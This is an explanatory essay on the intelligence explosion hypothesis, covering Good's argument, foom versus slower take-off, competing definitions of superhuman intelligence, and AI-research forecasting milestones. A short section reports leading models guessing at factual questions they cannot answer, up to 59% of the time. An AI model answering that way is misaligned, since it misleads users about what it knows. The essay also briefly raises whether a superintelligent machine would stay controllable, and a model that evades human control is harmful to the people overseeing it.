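# The intelligence explosion hypothesis: what "smarter than the smartest humans" means and whether a sudden take-off is needed

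## What the hypothesis claims

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is about what would happen if technology produced minds more capable than any human. People use their intelligence to make technology. If technology could make greater intelligence, the new minds could improve the technology that made them, and their successors could do the same. The modest version of the hypothesis is only that this would be a positive feedback loop, a process whose output strengthens its own input. The stronger version is that the loop would run away and quickly produce superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains.

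Artificial intelligence is the usual candidate for the technology. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, also included large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. For decades most of the discussion took place in popular books, workshops and internet forums. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought it a shame that academics had neglected the subject. It has since become practical, because AI companies now use their systems to help build the next ones.

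### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. The argument in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes up only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
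3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument is conditional, so it does not show that anyone will ever build an ultraintelligent machine. Good separately predicted that one would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. He got the date wrong, but that does not affect the conditional argument.

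The step from the third line to the fourth depends on two assumptions Good did not write down. The "better machines" must be better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, and the process must repeat. Chalmers filled in the reasoning. Suppose humans design the first ultraintelligent machine. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the next machine and its designer.

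That gives a rising sequence, but it need not rise far. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors score 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, every machine is smarter than the one that designed it and none ever reaches 200. Good's word "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) single out his sentence because, in their models, an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop is held back by something it cannot speed up, such as human labour or computing power.

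Good also attached a condition that later writers tend to drop. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". (He found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction; the blog post flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the full passage.) Chalmers ends his quotation just before the proviso, which concerns whether an explosion would benefit people and plays no part in the argument that one would happen. Good was hopeful about the benefits, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vinge, who did quote the proviso, thought that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

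### A core claim and a strong claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised much of the vocabulary of this debate, split the hypothesis into two claims in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches advanced AI. His core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so if technology can create minds smarter than the smartest existing humans, this "closes the loop and creates a positive feedback cycle". His example is people with brain-computer interfaces, who would probably use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces.

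Yudkowsky's starting condition is looser than Good's. Good starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human at everything, whereas Yudkowsky requires only minds smarter than the smartest humans, and they need not be machines. The phrase "closes the loop" also implies that the loop was open before, which critics such as Tim Tyler deny.

The strong claim is that each improvement in the cycle triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and would produce minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before physical limits stopped it. This sudden runaway growth is informally called "foom", as in the title of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book-length argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

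Someone can accept the core claim and reject the strong one because a feedback loop can be real but weak or slow. Suppose each improvement triggers only half as much further improvement. A first gain of 1 leads to further gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the total never exceeds 2, double the original gain. Now suppose each improvement triggers 1.1 further ones. The gains grow without limit, at least on paper, but the number of improvements per cycle takes about seven cycles to double. That is seven years if a cycle lasts a year, or a week if it lasts a day. The core claim is true in all of these cases, but foom describes at most the last.

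Yudkowsky later set out a range of positions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power, so reinvestment soon stops being worthwhile. In the "intelligence combustion", a view he tentatively attributes to Hanson, AI systems do a small part of the world economy's thinking at first and gradually come to do a large part. Economic growth speeds up enormously, with the world economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year, but no single system races ahead and people have some chance to react. Only the third position, the "intelligence explosion", has an AI that improves itself on short timescales without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. The two claims can be held separately, since a person who holds the middle position expects the loop to transform the world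 but does not expect foom.

Chalmers's version of the argument is also deliberately weaker than the strong claim. He argues that superintelligence would follow "soon after" AI that exceeds the best humans, and stipulates that "soon after" means within decades. He suspected that the step would be quicker, but his argument does not depend on that. His later response to commentators, *The Singularity: A Reply*, defines an intelligence explosion as a "rapid increase" to superintelligence, which puts some of the speed back into the definition. People who use the term may therefore disagree about whether speed is part of its meaning or a separate claim that needs proof.

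### Two other ideas with the same name

Yudkowsky's post was partly a complaint. People were using the word "singularity" for three different theses and then mashing them together.

One is accelerating change, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change builds on itself and so keeps getting faster, while people intuitively expect the future to bring roughly as much change as the past did. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. On this view, the curve continues through the arrival of smarter-than-human minds as it did through the arrival of the transistor, so crossing that threshold has no special importance.

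The other is the event horizon, which comes from Vinge. It claims that minds beyond the human level would make the future different in kind from anything before it. On the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it will move, you have to play at its level. You can still be fairly sure that it will beat you, which suggests that the claim of unpredictability needs qualifying. Vinge reported that science fiction writers, whose job was to imagine such futures, increasingly felt they had run into an opaque wall. He also believed in Good's runaway, so one person can belong to more than one school. But the event horizon is a thesis about what humans can know, and it would hold even if the smarter minds arrived slowly.

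The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims do not. Predicting 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes both that the future stays predictable and that the new minds do not change the trend. Decades of smooth exponential progress in hardware therefore support accelerating change, but they do not by themselves support foom, which predicts a departure from the earlier trend.

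### Level of ability or rate of progress

Good and Yudkowsky both start the process when a mind surpasses the best humans. The more recent *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets no such threshold. It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Three years of progress in three months, for instance, would be a twelvefold speed-up. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

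In their account, as AI systems get better and faster at AI R&D (the research and engineering that produce better AI systems), they add to the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it further. Chan and colleagues focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the acceleration comes from better algorithms, data and methods without more computing hardware. They do so because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while getting better chips usually means waiting years for factories.

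Either kind of definition can be met without the other. A company might run millions of AI researchers, each about as good as a strong human expert and none better than the best, and get years of progress in a few months. That would be an explosion by rate, even though no AI had passed Good's threshold. Or a laboratory might build a machine smarter than any human but find the next improvement so hard that progress continues at the old pace. Good's premise would then be true, but there would be no explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition.

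A rate is easier to measure than a ranking of minds, which makes this definition more useful to governments that want to know whether an explosion has begun. But "years of advances" means advances that would otherwise have taken years, and it is difficult to estimate what would otherwise have happened when AI already does part of the work. Chan and colleagues use the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years as their comparison and leave a precise test for future work.

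*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead puts the transition at the point where the loop becomes strong enough to amplify its own gains, whatever level of intelligence the systems have reached by then. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations behave this way, but the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on the subject expects it to happen literally. Chan and colleagues do not claim that growth will be infinite, so a sceptic can reject that idea without disagreeing with them.

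### Recursive self-improvement and take-off

The mechanism is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make more capable AI, which then contributes more. Definitions differ on how much of the work AI must do. Ord applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the term, in a report on Anthropic's own research agenda, for AI that merely helps to speed up AI research. Much apparent disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement is happening now comes from these different definitions, since it has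 already begun in the broad sense but not in the strict one.

The word "self" is also misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes clear that the loop can run through a company's worth of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, rather than one program rewriting its own code. The process is recursive because an improvement adds to the capacity for further improvement. A model that gets better at translating poetry has improved, but this does not contribute to the loop unless it also helps to build the next model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even real feedback of this kind, seen over a few generations of systems, does not show that progress will keep accelerating.

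Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, even if it lasts a century. The usual scale for its speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the scale: a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one could be over in minutes. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point in the transition after which most of the input to further improvement comes from the AI itself. "Hard take-off" is another name for foom.

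The hypothesis depends on several claims that can fail separately. "Smarter than the smartest humans" must name a threshold that a mind could pass or fail to pass, except under the definition by rate, which does not need one. Technology must be able to take a mind past that threshold, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not show that it can. The new minds must then improve the technology that made them, in a repeated cycle, and the threshold matters only if they do something that humans with good tools were not already doing. How much each cycle adds and how long it takes determine whether progress fades, holds steady or speeds up. Suddenness is a further claim, and a person can accept all the others and still expect the change to take decades.

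## What "smarter than the smartest humans" means

The phrase "smarter than the smartest humans" leaves open which abilities to compare, which humans count, and how large the lead must be. The choice of abilities matters because people and machines are good at some things and bad at others. The best-known definitions differ on these points, so a machine could satisfy one and fail another.

### Four definitions

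I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It must surpass people by a wide margin in every intellectual activity, so it doesn't qualify if a person can still keep up in even one. "Any man however clever" sets the standard at the best person in each activity, so the machine has to play chess better than the best player and negotiate better than the best diplomat. Since nobody is best at everything, the machine is in effect compared with an imaginary person who combines the best people's abilities.

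Eliezer Yudkowsky's looser condition, in his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is "smarter than the smartest existing humans". He does not say by how much or list the activities that count. The word "existing" sets the standard at people as they are now, so people who improved their own brains would cross the threshold instead of raising it. He specifies a large margin only in his strong claim.

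Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which is close to Yudkowsky's condition. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The levels assume a single overall measure of intelligence, which Chalmers grants for the sake of argument and later shows how to do without. He judges intelligence entirely by behaviour, so a machine can count as AI++ whether or not it is conscious. He also distinguishes intelligence from speed, so on his account a machine that reasons exactly as an average researcher does, but a thousand times faster, is no more intelligent than that researcher.

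Nick Bostrom would call the same machine superintelligent. His book *Superintelligence* uses the word for a mind whose thinking "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all" the fields that matter. A mind can qualify by working like a human one but much faster, by combining a great many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group, or by thinking much better than people do. The disagreement with Chalmers about speed matters in practice because a mind running a thousand times faster than a person gets through a year's thinking in about nine hours.

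Good's definition is the hardest starting condition to meet because a machine fails it by falling short in a single activity, whereas Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few weaknesses. Chalmers's AI++ requires a larger lead, but only on an overall measure, so a machine could qualify despite a weakness in one area. AI++ also describes the result of an explosion, so no machine needs to reach it for the loop to begin.

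### Which humans count

Good and Yudkowsky both compare the machine with individual people, but neither specifies which tools those people may use. A mathematician with a computer can do calculations that no unaided mathematician could finish in a lifetime, so the standard depends heavily on which tools are allowed.

Chalmers handles tools by stipulating that the baseline is current human standards, and that people with brain implants or other non-biological additions to their thinking count as artificial. This keeps the baseline fixed as technology improves. But a sufficiently well-equipped person would count as AI+, so someone could cross the threshold without building a separate machine. The line between an ordinary mind and an extended one is also hard to draw, because Chalmers was writing in 2010, when "current human standards" already covered people who relied on search engines and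 calculators.

Letting people use every tool causes a different problem. If the tools include the machine being tested, a person can submit the machine's answer as their own. The machine could then beat that person only if they made its answer worse, so no machine could ever pass. A workable test has to bar the human participants from using AI.

Comparing the machine with teams instead of individuals raises the standard again, and this affects Good's argument. If one person designed the machine, a machine better than that person at designing machines could improve on itself. But AI companies employ hundreds or thousands of people, who build on research by many more. A machine might outdo each of them separately and still be unable to do what they did together.

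Suppose 1,000 researchers build a machine that can do the work of three of them. One copy adds 0.3% to the company's research workforce and could not take over from its makers. Ten thousand copies add the equivalent of 30,000 researchers, thirty times the original staff, provided they do not just repeat one another's work. Together they could perhaps take over, even though each copy is no smarter than before. The number of copies the company can afford to run therefore matters as well as how smart each one is. Bostrom's definition takes this number into account, unlike Good's wording.

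The strictest standard would be that AI is smarter than all of humanity working together. The feedback loop does not require that much, because a company's AI systems could design their successors while the rest of humanity kept producing the chips and electricity.

### How to add up different abilities

A machine could be rated against the best human in each of three fields, with the best human set at 1. It might score 3 in mathematics, 2 in persuasion and 0.5 in physical handling, such as picking up and assembling objects. Whether it is smarter than the smartest humans depends on the rule for combining the scores.

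| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | (3 + 2 + 0.5) ÷ 3 | 1.83, passes |
| Weakest field | lowest of 3, 2 and 0.5 | 0.5, fails |
| Handling weighted at 80%, the others at 10% each | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 | 0.9, fails |

Good's "all" corresponds to the weakest-field rule. Excluding object handling because it is not an intellectual activity amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which is also a choice of weights. Whether a system meets Bostrom's "virtually all" depends on how many fields are listed, since one weak field out of three is a serious gap and one out of fifty may not be.

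An equally weighted average depends on how finely someone divides up the fields, so equal weights aren't neutral. If we split handling into ten skills, such as grasping, folding and pouring, and score the machine at 0.5 in each, the average over the twelve items is (3 + 2 + 5) ÷ 12, or 0.83, and the machine fails. If we split mathematics into ten instead, the average rises to 2.71.

The result also depends on the type of average. If the handling score is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the ordinary average of the three fields is 1.7, a comfortable pass, but the geometric average (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) is 0.84, a fail. The geometric average is the better choice for work that needs every ability at once because, unlike the ordinary average, it mostly prevents brilliance in one field from making up for near-incompetence in another.

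These choices matter less when comparing people with one another. Many psychologists accept that general intelligence, or *g*, exists as a common factor behind performance on many kinds of mental test. Someone who does well on one kind tends to do well on the others, so different weightings put people in roughly the same order. Other researchers regard *g* as a statistical artefact. Chalmers observes that even correlations that hold firmly among humans need not hold among artificial systems. If a machine can be superb at mathematics and clumsy at handling a cup, whether it counts as smarter than a person depends on how those abilities are weighted.

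Some researchers would measure how efficiently a system learns new abilities, rather than abilities like these. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as this efficiency. Chollet compares the capability a system gains with the input it needs, such as training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. A machine that beat every expert might still rank below humans by his standard if it had trained on far more text than anyone could read.

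### What counts as a large lead

Even if people agreed on what to measure, and on which of any two systems has more of it, they would still have to choose a scale. Ord illustrates this problem with Elo ratings, the numbers used to rank chess players, and thinks it gets much less attention than the lack of an agreed concept of intelligence.

The statistical model behind the ratings gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 10 has ten-to-one odds of beating a player of strength 1. The Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a tenfold ratio makes a gap of 400 points. If the best chess program's strength grows exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade, its Elo rating rises linearly, by 400 points a decade. When papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress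 elsewhere, the difference may therefore come from Elo's logarithmic scale.

Rescaling never changes who is ahead. A machine with a higher strength than another also has a higher Elo rating, so whether it is "smarter than the smartest humans" does not depend on the scale. "Far surpass", "greatly exceeds" and "orders of magnitude" do depend on the scale, because they refer to the size of a gap. Similarly, 20°C looks like twice 10°C, but on the kelvin scale it is only 3.5% higher. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, describes it as predicting machines "orders of magnitude more intelligent than their human creators". Its supporters often make similar claims, which make sense only if one amount of intelligence can be divided by another.

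Chalmers concedes that his argument depends on the scale. For any measure on which it succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. Suppose each machine scores 10% higher than its designer, so that the scores run 100, 110, 121 and so on. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these scores become 2, 2.041 and 2.083. The gains are then about 2.1% and 2.0%, and they keep shrinking, so steady growth becomes diminishing returns. Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting. That excludes bizarre scales, but even in chess, where everyone agrees on what winning is, it is not obvious that strength fits intuition better than Elo does.

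A measure can also rise sharply without anything very dramatic happening. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right, then 99%, then 99.9%. On average it makes its first mistake on the 10th task, then the 100th, then the 1,000th. If it ever became perfect, its unbroken run would be infinite, but its accuracy would only have risen gradually to 100%. Ord puts the time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, in roughly this class. Developed by the research organisation METR, it is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's test. The system might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning after its training, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

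### How uneven current systems are

The invented machine with its 3, 2 and 0.5 is plausible. Good wrote in 1965 that machines were better than people at fast, accurate routine calculation, while people were better at imagination (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). The profile has changed a good deal since then. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous conjectures in mathematics and out-persuaded debate champions, but they still dropped objects.

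Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put leading language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes. This is far from mastery, although the score is not a direct comparison with people, who would do such jobs with their own hands.

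Real robots are harder to control. The robotics company XDOF tests models on sixteen tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task thirty times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. GPT-6 Astra had managed 19.6% two months earlier. The newer model was the first AI to tie a knot and the first to unfold a T-shirt in this test; all 143 earlier valid attempts at the T-shirt had failed. The 41.2% average weights the sixteen tasks equally, so a laundry and a warehouse, which need different tasks done, might reasonably rate the same model differently.

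The weakness is shrinking fast, though how fast depends on the scale. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, scores them by their odds of beating an older system. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the leader's score grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in the next three months. If the score started at 1, it rose by 1.4 in the year and by about 19 in the three months, roughly fourteen times as much. On a logarithmic scale, such as Elo, the three-month gain was only about two and a half times the gain in the year before, which is the figure in Playground's summary. On a third measure, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% on five benchmarks. Most real-robot tasks remained unsolved.

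The unevenness extends beyond the use of hands. Artificial Analysis also tests how often models guess at factual questions rather than decline to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra, which did best with the humanoid, had the highest rate of the four models compared here. In November 2026 it guessed on 59% of the questions that it could not answer correctly. In late October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

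No current system meets Good's definition, since people still do better at some activities. The best systems might already pass if the standard were an average that gave mathematics and programming most of the weight. Two people could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AI is smarter than the smartest humans.

### Thresholds for AI research

Forecasters need thresholds that people could recognise when AI reaches them, and several have switched from general intelligence to ability at AI research. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the most detailed set. It separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

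| Milestone | What it requires | How the group makes it testable |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replaces an AI project's entire coding staff | With 5% of the project's computing power, the AIs alone are as productive as the human coders without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Automates all AI R&D | With 1% of the computing power, the AIs show as much research taste as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the best one |
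| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Leads the top researcher by twice that researcher's lead over the median one | Converts skill into rarity among humans |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation |
| Artificial superintelligence | Leads the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could do 95% of those jobs at that level |

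Despite its name, the Superhuman AI Researcher only has to match the best human in research taste, and it can be very bad at unrelated tasks, such as practising law or doing laundry. The definition limits computing power because an AI that equalled the best researcher but needed a whole data centre would be of little use.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the same group's latest forecast, gives a simpler test. Roughly, a company has reached this milestone when it would rather keep its AIs and fire all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This settles which humans the AIs are compared with. The AI Futures Project defines the Automated Coder in the same way, by whether the leading company would rather give up its human software engineers or its use of AI for coding.

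A test based on preference is weaker than one that requires full automation. A company might prefer AIs alone to people alone but still do best with both, because people remained better at a few tasks. Chan and colleagues define an explosion by the rate of progress, so the two cases would be equivalent under their definition if progress were equally fast in both. Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement requires an AI to develop its successor fully autonomously, so only full automation would meet it.

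The definitions of the milestones have also changed. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* required a Superhuman AI Researcher to do the best researcher's job thirty times faster, with thirty times as many copies running as the company had human researchers. The group dropped both multipliers in December 2025. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" in a forecast from spring 2025 is therefore considerably more powerful than one in a forecast from 2026.

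The meaning of "twice the lead" changed at the same time. Kokotajlo and Lifland first measured skill by the value of a researcher's labour, on a logarithmic scale. If the top researcher is worth four median ones, an AI whose lead over the top researcher is twice as large is worth sixteen top researchers. The later version measures how rare the AI's skill would be among endlessly many researchers drawn from the process that produced the real ones. That rarity is then converted into standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in statistics. Someone who is the best in a thousand stands about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. Adding twice that lead puts the AI at about 9.3, a level that roughly one researcher in 100 billion billion would reach. That is far more people than have ever lived, so nobody could check the conversion against real human performance. An AI that qualifies under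 one version might also fail to qualify under the other.

Ability at AI research may be better defined than intelligence, but it is still not easy to measure. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are rising fast in public models and becoming harder to measure as they rise.

The narrow and broad milestones could arrive at different times. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance of Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

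### The threshold that Good's argument needs

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument relies on only one, the design of machines. Because machine design is an intellectual activity, a machine that met his definition would be better at it than people are. The argument would work equally well for a machine that surpassed its makers at AI design but was bad at writing poetry.

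Three years earlier, Good (1962) had come close to putting it this way. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a baby, then one at the level of "the baby Newton" or better. People would educate that last machine, teach it "its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An explosive development in science would follow. This machine has a first-rate mind and knows how it works, but Good did not require it to far surpass everyone at everything.

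When the purpose is AI design, the weights should depend on how much each ability contributes to it. The hypothetical machine's 0.5 in handling hardly affects its ability to write better training software, though it would matter more if self-improvement depended on manufacturing chips. The decisive score, for ability at AI research, is missing from the example. If that were also 0.5, the machine would beat the best humans on an equally weighted average and still be a poor choice to design its successor. General superiority is therefore not enough for Good's inference unless it includes superiority at AI research, and it is not necessary either.

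AI research itself requires several abilities, and its pace depends heavily on the weakest one. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that if automated coders made writing experiments about a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only about five times faster, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to run. This is why the AI Futures Project treats automated coding as an early stage and focuses its later milestones on research taste.

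Chalmers gives a version of the argument that never mentions intelligence. It uses some ability G, such as programming, and requires two conditions. People must be able to build a system with more of G than they have themselves, and any increase in G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the level of G that a system can build into its successor. If people build a system with 1.1 times their own programming ability, that system can build one at least 1.1 times better than itself, and 49 such steps, counting the first, multiply the original ability more than a hundredfold. The argument depends mostly on the second condition, and a machine's rank among humans does not establish it. Chalmers allows that the sequence could start with a system far below human level overall if it could design better systems, though he doubts that anything less capable than people clearly has this ability.

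Most people care whether machines will cure diseases, wage wars or take their jobs, not how well they program. Chalmers uses H for an ability of the kind people care about. An explosion in G leads to one in H only if the two are connected, but the connection can be loose. For instance, a great designer of AI need not be good at folding shirts if it can build a system that is.

The robot results suggest that such connections exist. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system whose architecture was designed specifically to control robots. But the guessing rates show that abilities do not automatically improve together. Among four leading models, all highly capable in other respects, the one that makes up answers most often does so almost fifteen times as often as the one that does it least.

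## Whether technology can greatly exceed human intelligence

Good took for granted that human intelligence is not close to a ceiling, and his argument depends on this. If the best human minds were already about as good as minds can get, a machine might match them but could not design anything much better.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers faster minds, more minds working together and better minds, and technology could exceed human intelligence by producing any of them. A better mind has ideas that the others would probably never reach, though the distinction is not sharp, because enough fast searching sometimes finds what a better mind would have seen immediately. The distinction matters for the feedback loop because faster thinking barely helps a research project that spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish, whereas a better mind may choose a better experiment.

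### The limits of the brain

Neurons are much slower than computer hardware. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put their peak firing rate at about 200 times a second and the top speed of nerve signals at about 120 metres a second. Computer processors run at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times the neurons' rate. A nerve signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross the brain. Light in an optical fibre travels some 250 km in that time, so a machine could be spread across several cities and have no more internal delay than a brain.

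This ratio supports the claim that machine minds could be faster than human minds, but not that they could be ten million times faster, because it compares the speed of individual components rather than whole minds. The brain's billions of neurons work in parallel, and an AI system performs an enormous number of operations for each word it writes.

Human brains are also limited in size, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain uses only about 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. Current AI may use that power less efficiently than a brain does, but the available energy could support many more minds, or larger ones. Whether larger minds would be better depends on their design.

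The argument that minds could be better than ours comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and raised children, mostly in small groups without writing. Research mathematics is at most a few thousand years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved for it. Humans may be the first species good enough at abstract thought to start doing science, and there is no reason to expect the first to be the best possible. But this argument doesn't establish how much better minds could be, or how hard that improvement would be to achieve.

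### Differences between people

Human brains share one basic design and run on similar amounts of energy, yet a few mathematicians prove theorems that most people could not prove in a lifetime of trying. Fairly small differences between brains can therefore produce large differences in what people achieve. This supports the view that technology could produce minds better than human ones.

It is less clear whether the differences continue above the best humans. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of eighty billion about 6.7. Today's best person would then not be at the limit of human ability, because a larger population would produce someone better. However, test designers scale IQ scores to fit a bell curve, so the calculation cannot show how much more that person could do.

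Chess provides better evidence, though only for one narrow skill. For centuries nobody could have known how close the world champion came to perfect play. Programs are now rated hundreds of Elo points above the best human, so the champions were playing well below the highest possible level.

### What digital minds can do

A human expert takes about 25 years to raise and educate, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system as fast as it can find chips to run the copies. Copying could therefore produce more minds and, over time, better ones, because copies can share what they learn much more completely than people can. If engineers train a model on what one copy worked out, every later copy has the skill. Later copies could then start with experience that no single person could collect. However, copies of one system tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may all miss the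 same thing.

Anthropic describes an attempt of this kind on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then still open. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the AI working on parts of the task. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they produced a new lower bound on a related problem. The second attempt also went much deeper than the first, so the number of subagents alone cannot explain the improvement.

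### Embryo selection and brain implants

Yudkowsky's core claim also allows for smarter people, and one proposed way to produce them is embryo selection. Parents create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory reads the embryos' DNA, and the parents choose the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence.

The expected IQ gain from selecting the embryo with the highest predicted score is its average lead, in standard deviations, multiplied by the standard deviation of predicted scores among siblings. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that this standard deviation would be 7.5 IQ points if the scores captured every relevant genetic effect. The best of ten embryos leads the average by 1.54 standard deviations, so the gain would be about 11.5 points. Actual scores capture only part of the genetic effect, and Karavani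 and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores available then. In 2024, The Guardian reported that the American company Heliospect Genomics claimed a gain of more than six points from selecting among ten embryos.

These gains are relative to the parents' other embryos, not to the smartest people alive. Suppose both parents have an IQ of 145, 45 points above average. In the model that corresponds to the 7.5-point spread, children inherit on average about half of their parents' lead, so without selection they would average about 122. Perfect selection from ten embryos raises that to 134, still below the parents. If these children have children with partners selected in the same way, the next generation averages about 145 and the one after that about 157. With a gain of six points per generation,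 it takes four generations to get back to 145.

A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years. Even with perfect selection, the third generation would not be old enough to research a better method for about 90 years. So embryo selection could satisfy the premise by producing people smarter than anyone now alive, but the loop would still be very slow. Scientists might shorten it by turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, which has worked in mice, and running several rounds of selection in the laboratory before anyone was born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five such rounds might raise IQ by as much as 65 points, though the children would still have to grow up before they could do research.

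Brain-computer interfaces avoid this delay because adults can receive them. So far they have mainly restored lost abilities. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a device that decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. This is not evidence that an implant can make a healthy person reason better. A faster connection to a computer also would not speed up the neurons, and if the computer did more and more of the thinking, most of the gain would come from AI. Upgrades would still need surgery and clinical trials, so each one would probably take years.

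### AI proofs of open problems

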